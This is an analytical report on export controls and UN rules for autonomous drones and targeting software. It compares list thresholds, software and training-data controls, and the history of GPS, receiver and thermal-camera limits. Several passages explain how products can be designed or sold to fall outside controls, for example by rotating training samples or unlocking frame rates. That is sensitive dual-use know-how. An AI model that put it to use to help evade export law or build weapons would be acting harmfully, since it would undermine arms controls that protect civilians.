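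Neither aircraft entry covers a lone drone that steers itself into a vehicle and takes no evasive action. An exporter of such a drone has to check Category XII, which includes fire control systems, electro-optical guidance systems for ordnance, and electro-optical systems that track missiles or ordnance. It also lists infrared systems for mobile reconnaissance that recognise a tank-sized target in real time from more than 3 km away, and multispectral imaging systems that automatically classify or identify military targets. A small strike drone that locks on from a few hundred metres doesn't need long range or multispectral imaging.

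The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Munitions List* (2022) has the broadest wording. Its entry ML5 covers target acquisition and tracking systems, equipment for detection, recognition or identification, and equipment that combines data from several sensors. These include most of the perception and target-discrimination functions in the autonomy stack. ML5 would also cover a camera drone that detects a cyclist and keeps her in the frame, but its opening condition limits the entry to equipment "specially designed for military use".

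### Measured performance and military design

The entries for drones and their autonomy therefore fall into three groups. Some depend on a number that an engineer can measure or calculate, some on a function that the item performs, and some on what its makers designed it for.

| Entry | What brings an item under it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 9A012.a.2 | Three hours' endurance, beyond natural vision | Mostly a number |
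| Missile-technology controls | 300 km range, 500 kg payload, 20-litre dispenser | Numbers |
| Munitions List XII, navigation | Drift below 0.28 nautical miles per hour without outside fixes | A number |
| Munitions List VI, vessels | Autonomous navigation and hazard avoidance | A function |
| Munitions List VIII, swarming | Autonomous cooperation between drones | A function |
| Munitions List VIII, threat-adaptive flight | Automatic avoidance of hostile threats | A function with a military purpose |
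| Munitions List VIII, armed aircraft | Weapons on board, or special design to deliver munitions | A visible fact, or design |
| Wassenaar ML5 | Targeting and recognition equipment specially designed for military use | Design |

The navigation threshold comes close to the autonomy stack, and it shows why measuring performance isn't enough. It applies to systems whose position error grows by less than 0.28 nautical miles (about 520 metres) per hour, measured as the distance within which half of all results fall. The motion-sensor unit described earlier would be out by almost 65 km after an hour. That is more than a hundred times the threshold, so the unit would not need a licence under this paragraph, although it works well enough once a camera corrects it.

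When an entry depends on design, officials need a way to establish what the designers intended. American law does this in two stages. A part is a candidate for control if it has properties "peculiarly responsible" for the controlled characteristics, or if it is for use in or with a listed weapon. Several exclusions can then release it. One applies if an equivalent part is already used in an unlisted product that is in production. Another applies if documents from the time of development prove that the developers knew the part would go into both listed and unlisted products.

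Category XII has a similar rule for certain sensors "specially designed for a military end user". A sensor falls outside that description if its developers knew that civilian customers would use it too, or had no particular user in mind. This is a little perverse, because a company that plans from the beginning to sell a tracking camera to both film crews and infantry has a better chance of staying off the Munitions List than one that designs it for infantry alone, even though both cameras could do the same job on a battlefield.

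Germany's munitions list contains the same Wassenaar phrase, and the country's licensing office has to apply it to the same kinds of product. In principle, officials decide by design features, looking for properties that only a military purpose would explain, such as a weapon mounting or a connector for a military radio. An owner's later use of an ordinary product does not turn it into a munition. Small electronics often lack such features, so officials often treat first use as evidence of the designers' purpose. For example, a new tracking camera looks military if the firm delivers it to the army and only later offers it to broadcasters, but civilian if broadcasters bought it first.

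An official can check a product's first use against contracts and invoices, which are easier to verify than intentions. But a firm can choose the order of its sales. A start-up whose first paying customer is an army may find its product stuck with a military label, while a more careful rival avoids the label by selling a few dozen units to farmers first. Both methods make classification depend on a product's history, which an inspector cannot discover by testing it.

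### Four items and the entries that cover them

The usual order is to check the munitions list first, then the dual-use list, and then end-use rules if neither list covers the item. The four products below are hypothetical, with ordinary specifications.

A fixed-wing survey drone flies for 90 minutes at 60 km/h, photographing quarries and following preset waypoints. It has no weapon or military equipment, so it is not on the Munitions List. It can fly out of its operator's sight, which brings it into 9A012. Its range is 90 km, far short of the 300 km missile-technology line. Until August 13, it needed a national security licence for nearly every country because it could fly for more than an hour. Now it falls under 9A012.a.1, and a firm can sell it to most countries without a licence. With a four-hour endurance and a cruising speed of 90 km/h, the same aircraft would cross both the three-hour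 and the 300 km lines. Its ability to fly the whole route autonomously affects none of these results.

One crop-spraying drone has several rotors, carries 40 litres of pesticide and flies for 15 minutes along rows that the farmer has marked on a map. It can cover only a few kilometres and doesn't appear to belong on the Munitions List. But 40 litres is twice the limit in 9A120, and following the rows without a pilot meets that entry's autonomy condition, so the drone is subject to missile-technology controls. Since January a firm has been able to ship it to close partners under Strategic Trade Authorization, but a sale to most other countries typically needs an individual licence. The sprayer is therefore more tightly controlled than the survey drone, which can fly ten times as far. This makes sense as a precaution against spraying nerve agent, but very little as one against drones that hunt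 vehicles.

The January text of 9A012 did not cover a racing drone that weighs less than a kilogram, reaches 120 km/h and is steered through video goggles, because it flies for only eight minutes and the entry required 30. The new 9A012.a.1, as the Export Compliance Training Institute describes it, covers drones with an endurance below three hours and sets no minimum. Read literally, it covers the racing drone for the first time if the drone was designed for flight beyond natural vision, though only with light anti-terrorism controls. A drone designed for a small course in full view of the pilot might remain outside the entry.

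At full speed, the drone covers 16 km in eight minutes, more than enough for a short-range weapon. If the manufacturer fits an explosive charge or a grenade release mechanism, the drone moves to Category VIII, which covers aircraft that are armed or specially designed to deliver munitions. If a soldier tapes on the charge after export, the original classification was still correct. The dual-use entry covers conversion equipment only if it turns a crewed aircraft into an uncrewed one.

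A guidance board sold separately is a small computer that plugs in between a drone's camera and its flight controller. The operator marks an object in the picture, and the board steers the drone towards it. The board has no range or endurance of its own. It doesn't dodge threats or coordinate with other drones, so the two autonomy entries in Category VIII don't apply. If its maker developed it for strike drones and advertises its hit rate against vehicles, Category XII covers it as an electro-optical guidance system for ordnance, and in Wassenaar terms it is a tracking system specially designed for military use.

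Suppose another firm developed an equivalent board for filming sports and inspecting pipelines. The dual-use list has no numerical threshold for how well a device keeps a moving object in view, so 9A012 has no parameter that applies to the board, and the munitions entries don't fit. Separate rules cover software, but the board itself could probably be exported without a list-based licence, subject to end-use controls if the seller knows or has reason to suspect that the buyer is military. The two boards might have the same processor, camera input and tracking performance. Their advertisements and development records would distinguish them, and in Germany the identity of the first customer might too.

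## Software, training data and models: export rules and the negotiations over them

A guidance board for a strike drone may have the same processor and camera socket as one for a drone that films sports. Much of the value lies in the board's program and trained model, which a firm can sell by sending a file. Export lists cover software and technology as well as goods. Each category of the dual-use list has subcategories for them, and Wassenaar's munitions list has general entries for software (ML21) and technology (ML22). But Kolja Brockmann of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) finds that many governments are unsure how these rules apply to algorithms, training data and models.

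### Software and technology

An export control list can cover software in two ways. Governments can define a type of program by its technical parameters, as the United States did in 2020 for one narrow kind of image-analysis software. They can also rely on a general clause that covers any software "specially designed or modified" for the development, production or use of a controlled item.

The Wassenaar Arrangement defines technology as the specific information needed to develop, produce or use a product. This includes blueprints, formulae, manuals and technical help from an engineer, and Brockmann thinks it could conceivably include algorithms, training data and finished models. The lists control technology only if it is "required", meaning that it is what lets the item reach or exceed the controlled performance, characteristic or function.

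An invented example shows how much the word "required" leaves out. A firm's survey drone flies for 2 hours and 40 minutes, just under the American three-hour threshold. The firm then finds a better way to build battery packs, and the drone flies for 3 hours and 10 minutes. The know-how for the packs is required technology because it takes the drone past the threshold. The know-how for the wings is not, even though the drone can't fly without them, because the uncontrolled version used the same wings. Now the firm trains a neural network to find and follow vehicles. The network slightly reduces the drone's endurance because its computer uses battery power, so an entry based on endurance can't make its training data "required", however well the network finds vehicles.

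The answer might be different under the software clause. If the firm writes its tracking program specially for the drone that flies for 3 hours and 10 minutes, an official could treat it as software for using a controlled item. The same program written for the earlier drone would not be treated that way. Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Further Eases Export Controls for Drones* (2026) notes that the August rule also removed national security controls from software and technology for drones below the three-hour line. The rule therefore changed the legal status of a program written for a two-hour drone without any change to its code.

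A trained model is hard to classify because its weights resemble software, as part of a running program, and also technical data, as a record of how to do something. Either way, the rules cover targeting ability only through an entry that names it. ML5 names target acquisition and recognition equipment specially designed for military use. A set of labelled tank pictures could well be required for that function, and ML21 could cover the program that uses it.

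Software is generally exempt from control if the public can buy it at retail without restrictions or if it is in the public domain. Technology is generally exempt if it is in the public domain or counts as basic scientific research. Anybody can download object detectors of the kind a small drone needs, so a large part of drone perception is outside the lists regardless of its purpose. The public-domain exemption also means that if two firms write equivalent trackers, the one that sells its tracker under a confidential contract may have to show that it isn't specially designed for a weapon, while the one that has posted its tracker online generally need not. The exemption doesn't necessarily allow a firm to publish something already controlled, but a tracker written for film crews was never controlled, and no licensing office can recall it once it is online.

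According to Brockmann, catch-all controls cover unlisted software and technology meant for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or for a military end use in a country under a UN arms embargo. The army of a country under no such embargo can buy a civilian tracker without triggering either condition, although the United States and some other governments have broader military end-use rules.

### Where intent becomes visible

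Because so much depends on what a developer intended to make, Brockmann suggests looking for signs of purpose at each stage of a model's development. Developers first define what the model is for. They then collect and prepare data, choose a learning method and the classifiers that sort inputs into categories, and train the model, which sets its weights.

Officials could decide most cases if they could see the goals. But the goals are recorded in contracts and meeting notes, which a firm has no reason to send abroad with the model.

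Deep-learning algorithms are building blocks for AI of every kind. The same method trains a tumour detector and a tank detector, so it reveals almost nothing about a model's intended use. Developers usually share these algorithms openly, and Brockmann concludes that in most cases they would not be "required" even if the finished model were controlled. Export law therefore cannot do much about the part of AI that improves fastest, and it is hard to see how it could.

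A developer's purpose begins to show when it prepares training data. Developers have to structure, label and reduce raw footage, and they often augment it by adding altered copies of the pictures. Brockmann sees a growing degree of intent in this work. Suppose two companies start with the same 10,000 aerial photographs of roads. One counts traffic for a city and labels the vehicles as cars, buses and lorries. The other, a weapon maker, labels tanks by model, labels ambulances separately so that the weapon can avoid them, and adds copies of the pictures with artificial smoke. Nobody counting traffic would need the tank labels. But a careless weapon maker might settle for the label "lorry" and end up with a dataset exactly like the city's, so the evidence of military purpose is clearest for developers who take the most care over what their weapons hit.

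Some algorithms learn from large amounts of unlabelled data, which leaves no labels to inspect. An inspector can read the fixed list of categories in an ordinary detector, but newer detectors accept a written description of the object to look for, so the customer can supply a military category after delivery.

After training, a model's purpose becomes hard to identify, because the weights are a long file of numbers and an official can only run the model to see what it does. A detector that was excellent at detecting tanks but poor at detecting cars would be suspicious, but good performance on both would be little evidence of its purpose, since general-purpose detectors tend to improve at both.

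Brockmann notes that many arms producers collect and label their own data or commission a proprietary set, which makes it easier for authorities to show that the data are required or that the software is specially designed. This helps most with established arms firms, which are used to applying for licences, and least with general datasets or models sold off the shelf and later built into weapons. Brockmann accepts this limit and argues that controls can't cover every widely applicable dataset and model without seriously disrupting AI development and trade.

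Enforcement is difficult even when the classification is clear. A model crosses a border as a download, so customs officers have no shipment to inspect, and the authorities may need digital forensic audits to prove a violation. Some researchers and companies don't realise that they are exporters.

### The proposal to control military training data

In a February 2026 report on export controls for AI and drones, RAND, an American research organisation, considered making this middle stage a control point. The report is mainly about friction between the Commerce, Defense and State Departments. RAND reasons that American defence firms no longer have a large technical lead in either field, so strict controls on common hardware mostly push partners towards Chinese suppliers and weaken the industry that the controls are meant to protect.

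Two summaries differ over how firmly RAND backs shifting export controls from hardware to specialised military training data. ThinkTankWeekly's *Export Controls on Artificial Intelligence and Uncrewed Aircraft Systems* (2026) presents the shift as a recommendation. Pascal's *RAND's message is bracing*, a longer newsletter post written by ChatGPT, treats it as speculative, and the recommendations it lists are about research funding, forecasting, staffing and clearer agency roles.

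According to Pascal, rules on chips and computing power miss many kinds of drone autonomy because the software runs on hardware well below the limits. An older paper, *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compared controls on software, algorithms, data, chips and chip-making machines, and judged that controls on the machines were likely to be highly effective. That may be sound for very large models, but a tracker small enough to run on a drone doesn't need the newest chips.

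Military data, by contrast, may be scarce. Fewer legitimate businesses want data for flying without satellite positioning, dodging fire or manoeuvring against an opponent, and buyers may not find it on the ordinary market. Tunnel and bridge inspectors also fly without satellite signals, so a control on that data would affect them. Recordings of drones under fire, however, have hardly any civilian buyers. But a drone can hit a parked truck without dodging anything, so a control on the scarcest data would hold back sophisticated weapons and leave crude ones unaffected. That might still be worthwhile if sophisticated weapons are the main worry.

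A rule on models trained on military data would be hard to define. Officials would need criteria for what counts as military data, a method for recognising it, and a way to identify models trained on it. They would also need technical staff whom the Bureau of Industry and Security doesn't have. Suppose the rule covers any model for which more than 10 percent of the training pictures are military, and a firm trains a detector on 20,000 pictures of military vehicles and 30,000 civilian pictures. The military share is 40 percent. If the firm adds 170,000 civilian pictures, the share falls to about 9 percent, but the model has still learned from all 20,000 military pictures. A rule that covered models trained on any military picture would prevent this, but it would also cover models trained on general photo collections that include a military parade.

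Pascal's post adds that developers often have incomplete records of where their data came from, and that a rival who can't buy a dataset may be able to collect a similar one. The second point matters more for armies than for small groups, because an army at war films its own strikes every day. A small group without combat experience might find the data the hardest part of the weapon to get. As with the add-on that costs $90,000 to write, the control would restrict the group until somebody published or leaked the data.

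### Wassenaar and the consensus rule

A new export control on data or models would do little if only one country adopted it, and countries usually agree on shared controls through the Wassenaar Arrangement. Its 42 members decide by consensus, and Russia, a member, has blocked proposals for new controls since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. In September 2025 the European Commission responded by adding blocked items to the EU's own control list.

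The regime has not stopped altogether. A further EU update in September 2026 incorporated decisions that Wassenaar and two other export-control groups took in 2025, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026). It also included additional commitments that EU members had accepted within Wassenaar, presumably entries they supported without the agreement of all 42 members. The update added equipment for making and testing chips, some advanced computing circuits, and items linked to additive manufacturing (industrial 3D printing). Controls on advanced circuits matter for training large models, but those circuits are very different from the small computer that steers a drone into a truck.

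Members keep their negotiations confidential, and failed proposals usually leave no public trace, so outsiders have little way of knowing which entries on AI or autonomy governments have proposed without success. Brockmann suggests adding specific sensitive AI technologies, such as facial recognition, to the Wassenaar or EU lists, and writing parameters into the software and technology controls so that exporters can classify their data and models. For drone autonomy, the parameter might be how often a tracker finds the right vehicle again after losing sight of it. That number would matter both to weapon makers and to people who film cycle races. A parameter for models would give exporters clearer rules, which they would welcome, but it would face the same overlap between civilian and military uses.

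A 2020 University of Maryland report found that early list-based controls on AI were likely to be ineffective in most situations, particularly where the argument for them was economic, and warned that they could make AI's risks harder to reduce. It recommended outreach, better coordination between agencies, enforcement of catch-all rules and controls on investment instead. Its reasoning concerned technologies whose military uses nobody yet knew. The military uses of drones are now known, so the remaining objection to list-based controls on them is the overlap between civilian and military uses.

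Russia is unlikely to consent to a common control-list entry on terminal guidance while its own forces use the technology in Ukraine. The EU can adopt its own entry without Russia, and like-minded governments can copy it, but buyers can still turn to suppliers outside that group.

### The UN definition

Governments have also tried to deal with autonomous weapons themselves, not just the dual-use goods on Wassenaar's list. They have done this under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty with 128 member states that restricts arms such as booby traps and blinding lasers. A Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) spent three years working out the elements of a possible agreement.

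The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (December 18, 2025) describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a "functionally integrated combination" of one or more weapons with other technology that can find, choose and attack a target without an operator intervening in those tasks. A system still counts if an operator has set the target's parameters, or if the user means only to destroy objects. The draft would allow certain types of system to be excluded later. The word "functionally" was added late, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*. The addition probably allows a drone and the distant program that chooses its targets to count as one weapon, which would answer Bondar and Mande's concern about targeting software on servers.

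The group adopted its final text, which differs from the December draft, by consensus on September 4, 2026. Soon afterwards, Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*).

Just before adoption, the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, recorded how the group understood the definition. According to an automatic UN transcript, he said that the words "is capable of" govern all of it, and that it does not depend on the system's primary function or the purpose it was designed for. The group had considered proposals to include those criteria but had not adopted them. The UN text is therefore a test of capability, but unlike the dual-use lists it tests the capability of a weapon, so it does not cover a camera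 drone. Nigeria's delegate, in another UN transcript, praised the result as functional and technologically neutral.

Like the Pentagon's directive, the chair distinguished between attacking a particular formation that people have identified and letting the system decide what to attack within a class of targets, which brings it under the definition. But under the directive, an operator can use the same drone as a semi-autonomous weapon one day and an autonomous one the next. On the chair's reading, a drone that can choose among trucks seems to fall under the definition whenever somebody uses it, even if the operator has marked a single truck.

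The table applies the American lists and the UN definition to the same hypothetical products.

| Product | American lists since August 2026 | UN definition |
|---|---|---|
| Survey drone with 90 minutes' endurance | Light anti-terrorism controls | Outside, since it has no weapon |
| Crop sprayer with a 40-litre tank | Missile-technology controls | Outside, since it has no weapon |
| Tracking board for filming sports | Probably no list-based licence | Outside, since it is not a weapon by itself |
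| Racing drone with a factory-fitted charge, steered by hand | Munitions List | Outside, since the pilot selects the target |
| The same armed drone with software that picks out trucks itself | Munitions List | Inside |

The definition easily separates the survey drone from the weapon without a threshold for flight time or tank size. It matters most at the bottom of the table, where it separates one armed drone from another.

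Peaceful uses are safe mainly because they fall outside this scope, as the December draft contains no clause that protects them. Turkey evidently wanted more protection. According to the United Nations transcript, it stated for the record that nothing in the final report should affect legitimate research, development and industrial activity, or require anyone to share source code or training data. This is Turkey's own understanding and doesn't bind other states.

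### The review conference and its result

The convention's members met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide what to do with the text. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations on binding rules. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. But this convention also works by consensus, and the United States and Russia were opposed. The United States favoured voluntary norms, while Russia argued that the existing law of war already covers autonomous technology.

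The conference ended on November 21 with a two-year mandate for the expert group to "elaborate" an instrument in 2027 and 2028. States will decide only after the drafting whether it becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement but conceded that others might see the glass as half empty. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding deal within the year.

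### A weapon definition as an alternative to capability lists

The UN approach would burden civilians much less than a dual-use list. Farmers and film crews do not mount weapons on their drones, so almost none of them would need to know about the rule. It should also stay useful longer than an endurance threshold, because improving a civilian tracker does not turn it into a weapon, and nobody has to revise a number every few years.

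It can also regulate things that a licence cannot. Under the GGE on LAWS draft, states would limit the types of target, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of attacks a system can make on its own. They would also restrict its use to military objects and prevent it from significantly changing its mission parameters without a human, including through learning during the mission. A drone allowed to search for and attack targets for ten minutes within one square kilometre is less dangerous to civilians than the same drone operating without those limits over a district, even though its technical specifications are the same.

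The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) wants any binding instrument to go further. It would prohibit weapons designed or used to target people directly, and would restrict the rest to objectives that are military by nature. These include a tank, but not a lorry that is a target only because it is carrying shells. The rule fits what image recognition can do, since a network can learn the shape of a tank but can't detect shells under a tarpaulin.

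All this takes effect only after somebody has assembled the weapon, which is its weakness. Under the draft, states are to refrain from manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot be used in compliance with the law of war, with a narrow exception for training and countermeasures. That clause is the closest the draft comes to an export control, and it covers complete weapons, including ones that a state buys. A firm that ships the airframe, the board and the model separately is not exporting a weapon. Vaynman and Volpe warned that rules on behaviour may allow a response only after the damage is done, and the same applies here.

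Outsiders also cannot easily check a rule that rests on "is capable of". An army could field an armed drone whose software only follows a marked vehicle, then install an update that lets it choose among vehicles. An inspector who examined the drone before the update would not have found this ability, and one allowed to read the code afterwards would learn much that the army wants to keep secret. The draft asks states to review modifications that significantly affect how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, but each state would carry out its own review. The definition also appears to extend beyond the newest drones to air-defence guns that can pick out and fire on incoming missiles by themselves, which may be one reason the draft keeps open the possibility of excluding certain systems.

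For these reasons the UN text is a poor substitute for export controls, but it could make one kind of export control clearer. Brockmann observes that after years of discussion governments still have no agreed norm on which military uses of AI deserve special restriction, and suggests that they name the end uses that should trigger controls, such as fully autonomous weapons. The definition agreed in September could provide the wording. A licensing office would then ask whether a tracker is going into a system that selects and engages targets by itself, instead of trying to measure the tracker's performance. The office would still have to learn the tracker's end use from the buyer, and the catch-all rules that Brockmann describes require it to ask only if the destination is under a UN arms embargo or the weapon is nuclear, chemical or biological.

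## Historical evidence: technical thresholds and what became of them

Governments have already tried thresholds on several parts of the autonomy stack, and some are old enough to have a track record. Five of these cover navigation, flight autonomy, perception and target discrimination.

### Navigation: the blurred satellite signal

The Global Positioning System (GPS) broadcasts one signal that anyone can use and another, encrypted, for the armed forces of the United States and its allies. Through most of the 1990s, the American government deliberately degraded the public signal by adding small, constantly changing errors to the satellites' timing, a policy called Selective Availability. Light travels 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, so a timing error of 100 nanoseconds makes the measured distance to a satellite wrong by 30 metres. Civilian receivers were usually accurate to within about 100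 metres. Military receivers held keys that removed the errors.

Limiting civilian satellite positioning to an accuracy of about 100 metres looked sensible, because a ship in open water can tolerate an error that large but a missile aimed at a bunker can't. The policy also needed no licences or customs officers, because the satellites applied it to every civilian receiver at once, including those already sold.

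Users could correct for Selective Availability, the error that the US deliberately added to civilian GPS signals, because all the receivers in a region suffered nearly the same error. Suppose a surveyor sets up a receiver at a point with known coordinates, and it measures 20,200,060 metres to a satellite that is really 20,200,000 metres away. The surveyor can then radio the 60-metre correction to a colleague's receiver some kilometres off, and repeat this for every satellite every few seconds to keep up with the changing errors. This method, called differential correction, also removes most of the natural errors that the atmosphere causes, so a corrected civilian receiver could be more accurate than an uncorrected military one. During the 1990s the US Coast Guard built a network of radio beacons that sent such corrections to ships, so one part of the government was correcting errors that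 another part had added. The Pentagon had itself switched the errors off for much of the 1990–91 Gulf War, when it was short of military receivers and many of its troops carried civilian ones.

President Bill Clinton (2000), in *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals*, announced that the United States would stop degrading civilian GPS signals at midnight on May 1, 2000, and promised civilians up to ten times more accurate positions. His main reason was the benefit to civilian users, such as ambulance crews who need to know which side of a highway to go to. Threat assessments had concluded that the change would have "minimal impact on national security", and the United States had shown that it could deny the signal over a single region. A 1996 directive had already committed the government to ending the degradation by 2006.

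Clinton did not mention differential correction, so its part in the decision can only be inferred. It probably made the threat assessments easier to write, since a capable enemy could already correct most of the deliberate error. StrategyPage's *Electronic Weapons* (2000) put the accuracy of typical civilian receivers after the change at 10 to 30 metres, and that of expensive ones with differential correction at centimetres. In September 2007 the government decided to buy the next generation of satellites without Selective Availability, according to *Selective Availability*, a page on its GPS website.

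Regional denial is a different kind of control that restricts use in one area during a conflict, without affecting farmers and airlines elsewhere. It doesn't depend on any difference between civilian and military receivers, which may be why it outlasted the threshold.

The blurring would have made little difference to a drone that steers by its camera. It would have mattered for drones that fly to set coordinates, but those include parcel drones.

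### Navigation: speed limits on receivers

Export rules also control satellite receivers by speed, and this threshold has lasted. The Missile Technology Control Regime's list includes receivers for airborne use that can report a position while moving faster than 600 metres per second (2,160 km/h). An older entry on the US Munitions List applied to receivers that worked above 60,000 feet (18 km) and at 1,000 knots (1,850 km/h) or more. Makers of ordinary receivers usually comply by using firmware that stops reporting positions beyond the limit.

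This line has a basis in physics that the blurring never had. Without air resistance, an object launched at speed *v* can travel at most *v*²/*g*, where *g* is 9.8 metres per second squared. At 600 metres per second that is about 37 km. A ballistic missile with a range of 300 km has to reach roughly 1,700 metres per second, whatever its design.

Very few civilians travel that fast. An airliner cruises at about 250 metres per second, and only Concorde and its Soviet rival came near the limit. Satellites and research rockets exceed it, but their builders can buy unlocked receivers under licence. The worst side effect was on amateur balloonists. The American entry required both the speed and altitude conditions to be met, but some manufacturers cut their receivers off at 18 km whatever the speed. Weather balloons drift slowly up to 30 km, so these receivers stopped working partway through the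 flight.

The limit is fairly easy to get round. The format of the civilian signal is public, so a competent programmer can write receiver software with no cut-off. Moving towards a satellite at 600 metres per second shifts the signal's frequency by about 3 kilohertz, and the software can handle this by searching a slightly wider band. Long-range missiles also relied on inertial sensors for decades before GPS existed. The limit therefore denies missile builders one inexpensive way to improve accuracy, and it is hard to know how many programmes it slowed.

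The speed limit on satellite-navigation receivers survived because civilian customers never needed to exceed it. Companies have sold billions of receivers for phones and cars, and none of those receivers needs to work at twice the speed of sound. But survey firms always want drones that can stay up longer, so endurance limits come under commercial pressure every year.

None of this helps with small drones. The racing drone described earlier reaches 120 km/h, an eighteenth of the limit, and a subsonic cruise missile also flies well below it. A limit low enough to stop the racing drone would also disable navigation in a car on a motorway.

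### Flight autonomy: the criterion that covered almost everything

Export lists once controlled drones for being able to fly themselves. The November 2007 version of the annex to the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 1334/2000* (2000) put a drone under entry 9A012 if it had "an autonomous flight control and navigation capability", such as an autopilot with an inertial navigation system. The entry also covered drones that a person could fly beyond direct sight, for instance by television picture. These criteria included no figure for endurance, range or weight.

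This rule was better at catching weapons than those that followed. Its television criterion covered racing drones flown with video goggles, which the later 30-minute endurance threshold let through, and its autopilot criterion covered drones that fly themselves to a target. About the only drones it left out were model aircraft steered by eye.

The legal threshold also covered nearly every useful civilian drone. In 2007 this mattered little, because few civilians had one. Within a few years, hobbyists could download free autopilot software, run it on a small circuit board that cost a couple of hundred dollars, and take a model aeroplane over the threshold in an afternoon. Camera drones could hold their position and fly home out of the box.

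In December 2014, the Wassenaar members dropped the autonomy criterion from this part of the drone entry. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Summary of Changes* (2015) records only that they rewrote the entry. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2014 Plenary Agreements Implementation and Country Policy Amendments* (2015), the American rule that put the change into effect on May 21, 2015, briefly explains that governments had refined the drone controls after "taking note of the substantial progress of technology". The new tests were endurance and stability in gusts. The entry now covered only drones that could fly beyond the operator's sight, which had previously been one of two ways to qualify. That condition was still in the January 2026 text in the Federal Register.

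A quadcopter that flew itself around a building for 20 minutes, with its owner watching, came off the list after the change, although its software was the same. An aircraft that could fly for four hours stayed on the list, even though a pilot was at the controls throughout.

That revision also shows why a function is hard to keep on a control list. The members could keep their control on signal analysers, a kind of electronic test equipment, by doubling one bandwidth threshold from 85 to 170 megahertz to make room for a new Wi-Fi standard. Autonomous flight, as the old entry described it, was something a drone either had or lacked, so once ordinary drones had it, negotiators could either require licences for all of them or delete the criterion. They could have written a graded version, such as the distance a drone can fly without satellite signals, but they chose to measure the battery and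 the airframe.

The one-hour line that resulted lasted a little over eleven years in American law, which is respectable for consumer electronics.

### Perception: nine images a second

Thermal cameras form images from heat, so they work in darkness and through some smoke. Armies use them to find vehicles and people at night. Firefighters and roof inspectors also use them, and some cars carry them to warn drivers of deer. Wassenaar's dual-use list controls many of these cameras but exempts some, including common uncooled ones with a maximum frame rate of 9 hertz (nine images a second). Uncooled detectors are cheaper and need no refrigeration.

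The reasoning is that aiming at a moving vehicle requires smooth video, while finding a leaking window does not. Suppose a truck crosses a drone's view at 15 metres per second (54 km/h), 100 metres away, and the drone's camera has a 45-degree view and an image 640 pixels wide. Between consecutive images, the truck moves about 13 pixels at 9 hertz and 4 at 30 hertz.

But a truck 6 metres long takes up about 46 pixels, so even at 9 hertz its new position overlaps its old one and a tracker has a fair chance of matching the two. The drone's turning causes more trouble. If the drone turns at 90 degrees a second, the whole picture shifts about 140 pixels between images at 9 hertz, compared with 43 at 30 hertz, though software can correct for much of that using the drone's motion sensors. A drone approaching at 30 metres per second gets its last image at most about 3.3 metres before it hits, and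 the truck can move less than 2 metres in the time that remains. The 9-hertz limit clearly makes a weapon worse, particularly for a human pilot watching a jerky picture, but it probably doesn't prevent the weapon from hitting a truck that is parked or driving steadily.

A manufacturer can also cross the frame-rate limit at little cost, because a slow camera may contain a fast detector. The maker runs the detector at full speed and passes on only some of the images. How easily a buyer can restore the rest depends on how carefully the maker locked the device. Another exemption, for cameras in civilian cars, requires a mechanism that stops the camera working when someone removes it from the vehicle. That requirement is meant to make conversion difficult, which a frame-rate limit alone is not.

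The frame-rate threshold has hardly changed on paper, but governments have loosened the rules around it. The December 2014 revision changed the exemption for cameras in cars but not the one based on frame rate. In 2009 the United States stopped requiring licences to send many cameras of up to 60 hertz to about three dozen partner countries, provided the detector had no more than 111,000 elements, a limit just high enough to allow a common format of 384 by 288 pixels.

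China does not belong to the Wassenaar Arrangement, and Chinese manufacturers sell thermal cameras that run at 25, 30 or 50 hertz, above the regime's 9-hertz limit. DJI, the largest maker of civilian drones, offers 30 hertz on models for fire brigades and inspectors. The limit still matters to firms in member states, which can choose between a slower product with easy paperwork and a faster one that needs a licence. It is nearly irrelevant to buyers willing to order from China, although it may well have delayed some buyers before Chinese manufacturers caught up. Sales figures alone wouldn't show whether it did, because detectors also became cheaper in those years.

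### Target discrimination: the 2020 control on image-analysis software

On January 6, 2020 the United States tried to control software that learns to recognise objects from above. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020) created entry 0D521. It applied to software specially designed to train a deep convolutional neural network, a standard type of network for images, to analyse geospatial imagery and point clouds, which are sets of measured points that map a surface. The software had to meet all four of these criteria:

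1. It has a graphical interface in which the user identifies objects, such as vehicles or houses, to extract positive and negative samples.
2. It reduces variation between the positive samples by adjusting their scale, colour and rotation to a common standard.
3. It trains the network to detect the object from those samples.
4. It uses the trained network to find objects in the imagery, by matching the rotational pattern of the samples with that of the objects.

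An analyst might draw boxes around 200 trucks in satellite pictures, and around some sheds that look like trucks. The program turns all the trucks to face the same way, evens out their size and colour, and trains a network to find trucks in new pictures. Rotation matters because a truck seen from above can point in any direction, whereas a car's camera nearly always sees trucks with their wheels at the bottom. The second and fourth criteria therefore used a real technical difference to tie the entry to overhead images.

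Developers could also design software that did not meet the criteria. Instead of turning every truck to face north, a developer can make eight copies of each sample, rotated in steps of 45 degrees, and train the network on all of them. The 200 samples become 1,600 and training takes longer, but the program no longer rotates objects to a common orientation. A program that works by typed commands has no graphical interface, so it does not meet the first criterion. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (WSGR) advised that software missing any one criterion was probably outside the entry, but that separate programs that met all four when working together would probably fall inside it.

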